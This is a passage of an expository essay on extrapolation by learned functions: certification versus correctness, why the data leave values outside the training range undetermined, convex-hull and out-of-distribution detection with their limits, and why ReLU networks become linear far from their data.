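# What can be certified or explained about a learned function outside its training range

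## What it means to query a function outside its training range

A learned function is the fixed rule from inputs to outputs that results from fitting a model to data. The data are pairs, such as the dose a patient took and the response a doctor measured. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs are close to the recorded ones. After training, the numbers no longer change, and the model is a function f in the ordinary mathematical sense. The target function g is the true relation in the world between dose and response. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes machine learning at its most basic as the approximation of a real-world function by an internal one.

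The training inputs cover only some of the inputs that f accepts. Evaluating f outside the range they cover is called extrapolation. There, f still computes an output by the same arithmetic, and the output's form doesn't show that the input was outside the range. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who would like to apply the results of a drug trial on adults to infants. A formula fitted to the adults will return a figure for a patient who weighs four kilograms, in the same form as its figures for adults.

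Whether an input counts as "covered" depends on how coverage is defined. The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Both are the same interval when there is a single input variable and the data are spread over an interval, but they can differ greatly when there are many variables.

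### Three questions about one query

A network with two units is small enough to work by hand. Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), the most common building block of neural networks, and let

f(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5.

Suppose f is trained on three noise-free points of g(x) = x², at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, so its training range is [0, 1]. Suppose also that f passes through all three points and differs from g by at most 0.0625 between them.

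| x | f(x) | g(x) = x² | f(x) − g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | −5 |

Querying f at x = 3 raises questions of output, correctness and reasons. The output is 4.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 4, which anyone with the formula can compute without knowing anything about the world. The question of correctness is whether f(3) is close to g(3). It is not, since g(3) = 9, but finding that out requires knowing g. The question of reasons is why f outputs 4. Above x = 0.5 the second unit is off, so f reduces to 1.5x − 0.5, which extends the straight line through the last two training points. Both "certify" and "explain" mean something different for each question.

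To certify an output is to prove, under stated premises, that f has a stated property for every input in a stated set. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, gives the general form: for any input that meets a precondition, the network produces an output that meets a postcondition. Such a property concerns only input-output behaviour, not the network's internals. For the small network, we can certify that f(x) lies in [2.5, 4] for every x in [2, 3], because f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5 on that interval and rises from 2.5 to 4. This certificate covers infinitely many inputs, all outside the training range. For large networks, algorithms compute such bounds by carrying ranges of values through the layers.

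On the same interval, the true function g runs from 4 to 9. f is too low at every point, by 1.5 at the near end and by 5 at the far end. A certificate about f can be valid where f is wrong, because its proof does not involve g.

A proof that f is correct needs the true function g as a premise. Given g(x) = x², it is easy to prove that f stays within 0.0625 of g on [0, 1] and misses it by at least 1.5 on [2, 3]. In practice, people train a model because they lack the formula for g. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) replaces the formula with a specification that lists the relevant states of the world and describes the process that turns each state into an input for the network. In its case study, a network predicts a camera's offset and viewing angle, and the method proves the prediction correct within a tolerance for every input that the specified process can generate. The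 proof does not apply where the real scene departs from the specification.

A claim about why a function gives a particular output can also be certified if it concerns the computation. For example, it follows from the formula that the second unit contributes nothing for every x above 0.5.

An explanation can address each of the same questions. Explaining an output, in the sense of the first question, means giving a person a description from which they can predict f, such as "above 0.5, the output rises by 1.5 for each unit of x". In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) compare simplified models of this kind to a "do it yourself kit" that lets a practitioner answer what-if questions unaided. Explaining correctness means giving grounds to believe that f follows g at the query, such as a physical law or a measurement taken there. Explaining the reasons for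 an output means naming the parts of the computation, and perhaps of the training data, that produced it.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain in which the model approximates the phenomenon and the explanation approximates the model. An accurate explanation of the model does not make the model itself accurate. The account of why f(3) = 4 is complete and exact, but 4 is still the wrong answer. People easily mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the phenomenon. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how applied business research turns statements about how predictions vary with a feature into statements about how outcomes vary with it, usually without saying so. In the small example, the same mistake would be to conclude that the real quantity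 rises by 1.5 per unit near x = 3, when it actually rises by about 6.

In the row for x = −1, f is exactly right even though the input is outside the training range. Left of zero, f equals −x, which crosses x² at −1 and lies below it further left. So f can be right outside its training range, but one correct output there is little evidence that the next will be correct.

Trained networks behave in much the same way. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² on [−3, 3] with three 64-unit networks, each using a different common unit type. All three matched the curve almost exactly inside the interval and diverged from it immediately outside. But they report that a ReLU network trained on |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, extrapolates with essentially zero error when the training interval surrounds the corner. Since the same type of model fails on one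 target and succeeds on the other, one cannot tell from f alone whether it extrapolates correctly.

### Why the data leave correctness open

Perhaps more data would help. Consider a rival to x² as the true relation:

h(x) = x² − 2.5·ReLU(x − 1).

On [0, 1] the extra term is zero, so h equals x² exactly. At x = 3 the term subtracts 5, so h(3) = 4. The network's answer at x = 3 would be exactly right if h were the true function, but it is off by 5 if the true function is x². A million more measurements between 0 and 1 would not distinguish h from x².

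*Position* (2026) shows that if two mechanisms generate identically distributed data but give different answers to the query, any estimator has at least a 1/2 probability of answering wrongly under one of them, whatever the sample size. Because the data have the same distribution under both mechanisms, so do the estimator's answers, and no distribution can put more than half its weight on each of two different values. The paper constructs its competing mechanisms with a smooth bump, a function that is zero wherever there are data and positive at the query, so the problem does not depend on the kink in h.

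*Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) shows that continuity is enough for data to determine a function's value at any point in the support, even one that has zero probability of turning up exactly. If two continuous candidates differed at that point, they would differ throughout a small neighbourhood, and enough data would eventually land there and expose the difference. A point outside the support has a neighbourhood that the data never reach. The paper therefore calls agreement between candidates at such a point an extrapolation assumption, which has to come from the chosen class of models or from knowledge of the mechanism. The function g may not even be defined outside the support. If g(x) means "the average outcome among cases with input x", then a population of adults contains no average for infants, and *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric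 Statistical Inference* notes that only further assumptions define the function there.

Good test scores do not show how a function behaves outside its training range. Developers usually measure error on data they held back from training, but those points come from the same range as the rest. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined pipelines that can return many models with equally strong held-out scores. It found that such models could behave very differently in deployment, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. Deployments differ from training in several ways at once, so these results are evidence about practice but do not isolate the effect of extrapolation.

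One reasonable objection is that g may be analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. By a classical theorem that *ANGLE* (2026) relies on, two analytic functions that agree exactly on an interval agree everywhere on a connected domain where both are defined. Neither h nor a bump function is analytic, so this assumption rules them out. But the theorem requires exact agreement on the whole interval, and measurements are finite in number and usually noisy. Two analytic functions can be very close on an interval and diverge just outside it.

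### The sine and its polynomial twin

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use such a pair: sin(x) and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!. The root-mean-square gap between them on [−π, π] is 0.0016. At x = 3π, the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796.

In their Experiment 1.1, they trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 units each on 128 noise-free points of the sine in [−π, π] and tested it on [π, 3π]. One version took the raw number x as input, and an otherwise identical one took the pair (sin x, cos x), known as Fourier features. They also fitted sparse polynomials, which are short sums of powers of x up to the ninth, and repeated the raw-input runs with data from the Taylor polynomial. They scored each set of predictions beyond π twice, once against the sine and once against the Taylor polynomial.

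| Model and input | Data from | Error in range | Error beyond, if the sine is true | Error beyond, if the polynomial is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, raw x | sine | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Network, Fourier features | sine | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Network, raw x | polynomial | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| Sparse polynomial, raw x | sine | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 42.5% |
| Sparse polynomial, raw x | polynomial | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

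The percentages are average errors relative to the average size of the true values, so a model that always output zero would score 100%. Outside the training range, the raw network's error against the sine was above 100%, while its counterpart's was about 520 times smaller. Both had an in-range error of 0.3%, so that measure did not distinguish them.

The Fourier features work because x and x + 2π give the same pair of numbers, so a query in [π, 3π] gives the network the same kind of input as it received in training. Choosing these features assumes a period of 2π, and if the polynomial were the true function, the same predictions would be 99.8% off. One of the two features is also the correct answer, so the network only has to pass it through. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that networks can extrapolate, but it shows very clearly that a close fit within the training range does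 not determine how the function continues outside it. The sparse polynomial, fitted to sine data, also matched the sine within the range but diverged toward the polynomial outside it.

### How much a finite sample can reveal

Aguilar and colleagues' Proposition 1 states the limit for noisy data. Suppose the truth is one of two known functions whose root-mean-square gap over the training inputs is at most ε. Someone observes n points, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and applies any test whatever to decide which function produced them. Define

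t = √n · ε / σ.

Then, in the less favourable of the two cases, the test picks the right function with probability at most Φ(t/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The proof bounds the average of the two success rates, since the worse one cannot exceed it. For fixed inputs, the n observations form one point in n-dimensional space, scattered around one of two known centres a distance S apart, where S² is the sum of the squared gaps at the inputs. The best possible test picks the nearer centre and is right with probability Φ(S/2σ). When the inputs vary, S² is at most nε² on average. The success rate grows ever more slowly as S² increases, so its average over the inputs is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ).

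With a gap of 0.01, noise of 0.1 and n = 100, t = 10 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 1, and no test can guarantee a success rate above Φ(0.5), about 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With n = 10,000, t is 10 and the ceiling is Φ(5), which is almost 1. If the gap really is 0.01, picking the nearer centre then almost always tells the two functions apart. For the sine and its polynomial, with their gap of 0.0016 and the same noise, the ceiling is about 54% at 128 points and does not reach 95% until about 42,000 points.

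Cross-validation repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and scores it on the rest. It has the same limit because it uses only the same observations.

Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition has limits. Experiment 1.1 has no noise, so the bound does not restrict any test there, and in principle a single input where the two functions differ is enough to tell them apart. The problem in that experiment comes from the learning procedures rather than from a lack of information in the data. A further trial with slight noise shows the same thing. Cross-validation had to choose among four sets of features, given 200 points of a sine. It chose the Fourier features in 244 of 300 runs and a polynomial in the other 56, although the bound would have allowed near-perfect selection.

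Even large samples can distinguish two functions only if they differ somewhere in the range. The gap between x² and h on [0, 1] is zero, so t is zero and the ceiling stays at Φ(0) = 1/2 for every n.

### The difference from no free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, impossibility results that David Wolpert published in the 1990s, may sound similar. They concern error at inputs absent from the training set, including those between training points. Every learning algorithm has the same average error on these inputs when all conceivable target functions are weighted equally. Under that weighting, interpolation is as hopeless as extrapolation, since the values at 0.4 and 0.6 give no information about the value at 0.5.

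Few people believe they live in that world, and even a modest assumption such as smoothness rules it out. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) that standard algorithms take a model as input as well as data, and that one can justify the algorithms relative to that model.

Proposition 1 still holds under the remedy because it needs only two candidate functions, not all conceivable ones. The sine and its polynomial are both infinitely differentiable, so requiring more smoothness rules out neither. The proposition also depends on the sample size, whereas the no-free-lunch average is the same at every n. Data from beyond the edge does help, though it would not change the no-free-lunch result. One accurate measurement at x = 2 distinguishes x² from h, since x² equals 4 there and h equals 1.5. But the measurement also moves the edge of the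 data to 2, and the function x² − 5·ReLU(x − 2) agrees with x² up to that new edge and again equals 4 at x = 3, where x² equals 9.

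## Deciding whether a query lies outside the training data

With one input variable, it is easy to see whether a query lies outside the training data. The small network's data run from 0 to 1, so 3 is outside. But a patient's record can have 23 variables and a photograph more than 100,000, so deciding requires choosing a test. Most tests compare the query with the training inputs, which doesn't determine whether f is correct at the query.

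### Feature ranges

The test that takes the least computation compares each feature of the query with that feature's smallest and largest training values. It needs two stored numbers per feature and produces a list that anyone can read, such as "age 71, training maximum 60". Any query it flags is also outside the convex hull of the training data, because a weighted average of training values must lie between the smallest and largest of them.

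Checking whether each feature falls within its training range can miss new combinations of features. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives the example of a training set of patients aged 25 to 60 in which the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient passes every range check, although the training set contains no Hispanic patients over 40. With 23 features, there are so many possible combinations that passing all 23 checks is weak evidence that the training data cover the query.

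### The convex hull as an optimisation problem

The hull test identifies this patient as outside the training data. If "Hispanic" is coded as 1 and everyone else as 0, a weighted average of training patients equals 1 in that column only when all the weight is on Hispanic patients, and no weighted average of their ages equals 50.

Yousefzadeh and Cao find both the answer and a distance by solving one optimisation problem. Let x be the query, x₁ to xₙ the training points, and w₁ to wₙ their weights. Choose the weights to

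minimise ‖w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − x‖, subject to w₁ + … + wₙ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. The minimum is zero exactly when x is in the hull. Otherwise the best average is the point of the hull nearest to x, known as the projection of x. The difference between x and its projection shows which features would have to change to bring the query inside, and by how much.

Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is (0.9, 0.9). Each of the query's coordinates is within the range of the training data, but the query is outside the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. The coordinates of any such average sum to at most 1, and the query's sum to 1.8. The nearest average has weights 0, ½ and ½, so the query's projection onto the hull is (0.5, 0.5), about 0.57 from the query.

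If all features are continuous, finding the projection is a convex least-squares problem, and fast algorithms find the true minimum. Categorical features need an extra constraint, because a weighted average of a nurse, a farmer and a programmer could be 20% nurse, 50% farmer and 30% programmer. Yousefzadeh and Cao give each occupation its own column and require the projection to have a 0 or a 1 in every such column, with at most one 1.

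This constraint changes the nearest point for a query outside the hull and makes finding that point a non-convex problem. It does not change which queries are inside the hull, because matching a query's zeros and ones exactly already requires all the weight to be on training points in the same categories. Yousefzadeh and Cao first solve the problem without the constraint and then impose it gradually. One could also solve a separate convex problem for each combination of categories in the data and keep the closest answer.

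The nearest point also depends on which categories the analyst holds fixed. One person in the census data is a 55-year-old unmarried woman from Thailand, an executive with a master's degree. If her type of work is the only category that may change, the nearest point in the hull is a 26-year-old Thai woman in clerical work with less education. If country, race and sex may change as well, the nearest point is a mixture of white and Black men with an average age of 42.

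### How often ordinary cases fall outside the hull

Yousefzadeh and Cao ran the hull test on three datasets. The test points in each dataset came from the same collection as the training points, so the results show how often ordinary cases fall outside the hull.

The Adult income dataset has census records of 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing. Of the test records, 52% were considerably outside the hull. These include 7% for whom no training record had the same sex, race, country of origin, type of employer and marital status. The other 45% were outside because of continuous features such as age. Moving them to the hull would, on average, change years of education by 29% and weekly working hours by 27%.

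On a 23-feature credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, the share outside was 54%. The paper describes the rows as traders who buy and sell goods, currency and stock. This looks wrong, because its own table of features explains "trades" as credit accounts, and the other features, such as delinquencies and recent inquiries, fit people applying for credit.

The same table contains −7 and −8 as values of quantities that cannot be negative, such as the number of months since the last inquiry. These are almost certainly codes for missing or inapplicable entries, but the projection treats them as numbers. For the one applicant shown in detail, it moves the instalment burden from −8 to 12, which accounts for 29% of the squared distance.

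The FICO distances are therefore unreliable, but the 54% share outside the hull is more trustworthy. If each code had its own 0/1 column, the original column would be a weighted sum of the new ones, so anyone inside the hull under the new coding would also be inside it under the old. Coding the values separately could not lower the share outside.

The largest dataset contains 1,048,575 health records of HIV-positive US veterans, also with 23 features. About 15% of the 209,715 test records were considerably outside the hull of the other 838,860. One feature is the number of days between visits, so each record is probably one visit, and a random split can put the same patient in both the training and test sets. The share outside the hull may well be higher for patients new to the system.

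The veterans' data also show how much distance depends on units. Yousefzadeh and Cao describe a patient at a distance of 189 from the hull, close to the average of 175 for records outside it. His creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is 10.9, compared with 1.1 for his projection onto the hull. A doctor would notice this tenfold difference, but it contributes only about 0.3% of the squared distance. Platelet counts, which run in the hundreds, contribute 42%. Changing units does not affect whether a record lies inside the hull, because it rescales a feature and all its averages by the same factor.

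### Why the hull test stops working in high dimension

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that a new point almost never falls inside the hull once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, and give the threshold as

N = 2^(d/2) / d.

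When d is large, a new point should almost surely be inside if there are more than N training points, and outside if there are fewer. The formula gives an N of about 1.1 × 10¹³ for d = 100 and about 126 for d = 23.

This is the wrong threshold for the question. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that, for large d, a new point from the ball is inside with probability e^(−x) when the number of training points is about

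n = (d / 2x)^(d/2).

An even chance corresponds to x = ln 2, or about 0.69, which requires about 10¹⁴ points for d = 23 and about 10⁹³ for d = 100. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) likewise describes the threshold for the ball as growing faster than any exponential in d, unlike the threshold for a cube. The smaller figure seems instead to be the number of points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the rest.

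For the ball, the correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' case, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 23 dimensions, the outer tenth of the radius contains 91% of the volume, since 1 − 0.9²³ ≈ 0.91. The hull's flat faces stretch between training points and cut off most of this outer layer.

Real data can fall inside the hull far more often than Bonnet and colleagues' formula predicts. For 838,860 points in 23 dimensions, the formula puts about 3% of new points inside the hull, compared with about 85% in the veterans' data. The formula is exact only in the limit of large d, but a gap this wide must come mostly from the data. Medical measurements cluster around typical values, and a few patients with extreme values stretch the hull around everyone else.

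Balestriero and colleagues also tested whether the hull test works better on data with a simple underlying structure. They generated points along a curve that winds through a space of d dimensions. One number is enough to locate a point on such a curve, but the amount of data needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with d. When they instead placed the data in a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, the dimension of the larger space made no difference. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data.

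Their main experiment used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They converted each image into 512 numbers using a random linear map, an untrained image network called ResNet-18, or the same network after training on ImageNet. They then took 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and measured the share of test images inside the hull.

| Images | Random linear map (10 / 20 / 30 numbers) | Untrained network (10 / 20 / 30) | Trained network (10 / 20 / 30) |
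|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% / 12% / 0% | 94% / 21% / 0% | 95% / 52% / 14% |
| CIFAR | 89% / 41% / 15% | 88% / 23% / 0% | 92% / 21% / 0% |
| ImageNet | 81% / 48% / 22% | 91% / 30% / 3% | 90% / 26% / 1% |

An image outside the hull on 30 of the numbers is also outside on all 512, because each extra number adds a condition that the convex weights must meet. The share of images inside the hull therefore can't be higher for the full set. Training the network did not bring the photographs inside the hull, which counters the suggestion that networks interpolate in their internal representation even if they extrapolate in pixels.

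### Whether being outside predicts error

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether new cases fall inside the convex hull of the training data does not indicate how accurate a model will be on them. Some image classifiers outperform people even though almost all the images they are tested on lie outside the hull. Yousefzadeh and Cao agree that a point outside the hull can come from the same distribution as the training data. But they cite earlier studies, several of them from psychology, in which people and models made more mistakes when extrapolating, and they want systems to report when they are extrapolating.

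The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different kinds of data. If every test image is outside the hull, the hull test cannot separate good predictions from bad ones. On a table with 23 features, it splits the cases into two sizeable groups, and one may well have a higher error rate. Neither paper compares a model's error inside the hull with its error outside, though this would be easy on the Adult data, which include the incomes. Balestriero and colleagues have shown that a model can extrapolate without failing, but failure may still be more common outside the hull.

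The distance to the hull has the same weakness as a yes or no, though it might be more informative. In the small example, the queries −1 and 2 are both at distance 1 from the training range, but f is exactly right at one and off by 1.5 at the other. The error can even fall as the distance grows. If the true function is the rival h from the previous section, f is off by 1 at x = 2 and exactly right at x = 3. Distance limits the error only if we also assume something about how fast the true function can change.

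### Distance and density

The convex hull of the training data can include regions that contain no data. If all the patients in a trial were aged 20 to 30 or 70 to 80, a 50-year-old is inside the hull but 20 years from the nearest patient. Measuring the distance from the query to the nearest training point, or the average distance to the nearest few, exposes such gaps. This test requires the query, the training points and a way of measuring distance, and someone has to choose the threshold above which to flag the query.

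The choice of distance measure matters, as the creatinine example showed. A common remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query is from the mean of the data in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between features. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. For a query (a, b), the squared distance is

(a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

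The query (2, 2) is at distance 2.1, and (2, −2) is at distance 8.9. In both queries, each feature is two standard deviations from its mean, but the second has one feature high and the other low, which rarely happens in the data. This measure solves the problem of units, since rescaling a feature rescales its standard deviation too. But it works badly for the trial of young and old patients, because their average age is near 50, so the 50-year-old looks typical.

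A density method estimates how thickly the training data lie around each point and flags queries where the estimate is low. It can represent several clusters, but its results depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose training doses are spread evenly from 1 to 100 milligrams. On a logarithmic scale, the same doses are about 100 times denser near 100 milligrams than near 1 milligram. A threshold that flags none of these doses in milligrams may flag the small ones on the logarithmic scale.

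### Learned detectors

Distances between raw pixels correspond poorly to differences in what a photograph shows, so developers often compute a score from a trained network instead. They use the score for out-of-distribution detection, which means telling inputs from the training distribution apart from inputs from any other distribution, here called foreign inputs.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, sort the practical methods into four families. Distance methods and density methods both apply the ideas above, often to a network's internal representation. Reconstruction methods compress an input, rebuild it, and use the difference from the original as a warning sign. Classification methods start from a classifier's output. The earliest of these flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low, and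 later versions rescale the scores or use activations inside the network.

The small network shows the weakness of the early version. Suppose f is the score for "yes" against "no", which the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns into a probability. Inside the training range, f lies between 0 and 1, so the probability of "yes" is between 50% and 73%. At x = 3, the score is 4 and the probability is 98%. A detector that treats low confidence as a warning would accept this query more readily than any training point.

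Developers can also train a detector on examples of foreign inputs, which Garov and Chaudhuri say often improves performance. But those examples are only a sample of the foreign inputs the detector may later receive.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen foreign one, with ties counting as half. The AUC does not depend on the proportion of foreign inputs in use, but the share of warnings that are false does. If a detector flags 95% of foreign inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and 1 query in 100 is foreign, then 10,000 queries produce 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so 84% of the warnings are false.

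### When detection is possible at all

A detector usually has to learn from ordinary inputs alone. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when such inputs are enough in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They considered a set of possible situations, each pairing a training distribution with a foreign one. Detection is learnable for the set if there is an algorithm whose error rate approaches the lowest achievable in every situation as its training data grows, with one guaranteed rate of improvement for all of them.

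If detection must work in every possible situation, it is not learnable for any useful class of detectors, because foreign inputs can overlap with ordinary ones. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and half of all later queries are foreign. If the foreign queries lie in [0.9, 1], flagging that strip gives an error rate of 5%, and accepting it gives 50%. If they lie in [2, 3], flagging the strip still causes a 5% error, and accepting it causes none. The training data are identical in both situations, so more training data cannot help determine which rule to use.

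Detection can remain unlearnable even when ordinary and foreign inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition. But when the task is only to separate ordinary inputs from foreign ones, learning in the finite case requires a class of detectors that contains almost every possible rule for accepting or rejecting inputs.

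They obtain a more useful result by assuming a finite list of possible training distributions and a bounded set of inputs. Under these assumptions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each training distribution, a single rule comes close to the best possible performance on ordinary inputs and on every kind of foreign input that may accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

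Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the unknown distribution, which they call non-uniform learnability. Even under this definition, the absence of overlap does not guarantee learnability. In their counterexample, each candidate rule accepts all of [0, 1] except a single point, and that point cannot be determined from a finite sample. This class of rules is very simple by the usual measure of learning theory, so the example also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that such simplicity is sufficient when a perfect rule exists.

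Stronger assumptions help. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results. "None" means that no detector works in every situation that meets the assumption.

| Assumption | Detector that works | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Supports do not overlap | None | No |
| Supports are more than a known distance τ apart | Accept anything within τ of a training point | Only if the width of the training support has a known limit |
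| No overlap, and the training or the foreign density changes at a limited rate | Accept regions of high estimated density, or points close to training data | Only if the width of the training support has a known limit |
| No overlap, and the training support is convex, with two or more features | None | No |
| The same, and the training distribution has a density | Accept the convex hull of the training points | No |

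The rule in the second row accepts a query only if it lies within τ of a training point, where the assumption rules out foreign inputs. With training points at 0, 0.5 and 1 and τ = 0.2, it accepts [−0.2, 0.2], [0.3, 0.7] and [0.8, 1.2]. It rejects 0.25, which lies within the range of the data, because that query is more than 0.2 from every training point and could be a foreign input. Further training points would fill the gap. The rule accepts 1.1, which lies beyond the data, because it is within 0.2 of the training point at 1. This decision does not depend on whether f is accurate at 1.1.

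The fourth row shows how the hull test can fail even on a convex support. If a disc has 99% of the probability spread evenly around its rim and 1% inside, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at the sampled points, so it contains at most 1% of the probability. At least 99% of new inputs from the same distribution would fall outside it, however large the sample. The density condition in the fifth row excludes this case, because a distribution with a density puts no probability on a curve. But such a distribution can still put most of its probability in a thin band next to the rim, and the thinner the band, the more data the test needs. No sample size is therefore sufficient for every case, and a developer with 838,860 records cannot tell from the theorem whether they are enough.

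All these assumptions concern foreign inputs that nobody has collected before training, so the training data cannot confirm them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on standard benchmarks partly because the foreign images there are well separated from the ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues' theory likewise supports detection when images differ clearly in content and style. If a hospital's new patients are only slightly older and sicker than its previous ones, the two groups are not clearly separated, so a high benchmark score is poor evidence that a detector would flag the new patients.

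## What common model types do far from their data

A detector can flag a query as outside the training data, but f still returns an output there. The type of model often determines the general shape of f far from the data, so someone who knows only the type can describe much of f's behavior there without inspecting any weights. Knowing the type doesn't establish whether the target g has the same shape.

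### Why ReLU networks end in straight lines

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and computes a single linear function plus a constant on each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that every ray from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The regions are convex, so a ray cannot re-enter one it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, there must be a last crossing. Beyond it, f changes at a constant rate along the ray. The argument also covers networks with convolutions, skip connections and max pooling, because these keep f piecewise linear.

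The small network's only kinks are at 0 and 0.5. It follows the line −x to the left of them and 1.5x − 0.5 to the right, so its error against x² grows without limit in both directions. At x = 10, the network outputs 14.5, while the true value is 100.

This argument does not establish where the last crossing lies. In principle, a large network could bend many times outside the training range before it straightens. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies how soon the straight line begins. Its Theorem 1 concerns an idealised network in the neural tangent kernel regime. The network has two layers and infinitely many hidden units, starts from random weights with a particular scaling, and learns by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. In this limit, training gives the same function as kernel regression, which predicts from the similarities between the query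 and the training points, using a similarity measure that stays fixed throughout training.

Such a network can have infinitely many kinks, so counting regions no longer helps. Theorem 1 instead follows the slope of f along a direction v. At distance t from the origin, for a further step h,

[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β as t → ∞,

where the constant β depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β once t is of the order of 1/ε, so halving the tolerance requires going about twice as far out.

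Looking at a single hidden unit helps explain the rate. Along the ray x = tv, the unit ReLU(w·x + b) has its kink at t = −b/(w·v). The kink lies beyond a given t only if |w·v| < |b|/t, and the share of randomly drawn weights that meet this condition falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary finite networks, under more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions, took about 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training range, and fitted a straight line to them. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, meaning the line accounted for over 99% of the variation in the predictions. They write "always" in the main text and report the 96% figure in the appendix.

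This is good evidence that the networks become nearly linear soon after they leave the training range, though R² can be high even for a curved function. If the data end at 1, the predictions run from 1 to 11, and a straight line fitted to x² over that range would have an R² of about 0.96.

The measurements matter because real networks depart from the idealised regime. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) points out that the measure of similarity in a finite network changes during training. The paper derives a kernel formula for networks trained on small random batches, as is usual, but the formula assumes smooth units, so it does not cover ReLU.

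### When the straight line is correct

A network that extrapolates in straight lines can still get a linear target wrong, depending on the training data. Suppose the target is g(x) = x and all the training points lie in [0, 1]. The function ReLU(x) fits them perfectly, but at x = −2 it outputs 0 instead of −2. A ReLU network can have a different slope on each side of a kink, and data from one side do not determine the slope on the other.

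Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues excludes this failure in the idealised regime when the target is linear, g(x) = β·x, and the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin. As the number of training points grows, f(x) then converges in probability to β·x at every x. With d features, 2d training points are enough for exact recovery if they consist of one point along each of d perpendicular directions and the mirror image of each. Xu and colleagues computed the infinitely wide network exactly on 100 datasets of this kind and found no error beyond rounding.

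Ordinary linear regression needs only d linearly independent points to learn the same target. Ages, weights and doses are never negative, so raw medical data fail the condition for networks. Subtracting the average from each feature may fix this, but it also adds a constant term to the target, which the theorem as stated does not cover. In experiments with finite networks, the error rose sharply when Xu and colleagues fixed one feature at 0.1 or restricted some features to only positive or only negative values.

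Xu and colleagues' networks generally failed to extrapolate on curved targets, such as quadratics, cosines and square roots. The networks did better on the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin, but only with suitable training settings. Xu and colleagues use the linear result to explain why some graph networks that learn algorithms extrapolate well.

Rocha and colleagues add that every kink of the target must lie inside the training range. A ReLU network can exactly represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but training data that cover only three of them contain no information about the other 47.

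### Confidence far from the data

For classifiers, the straight lines lead to extreme confidence. A classifier usually computes one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula. With two classes A and B,

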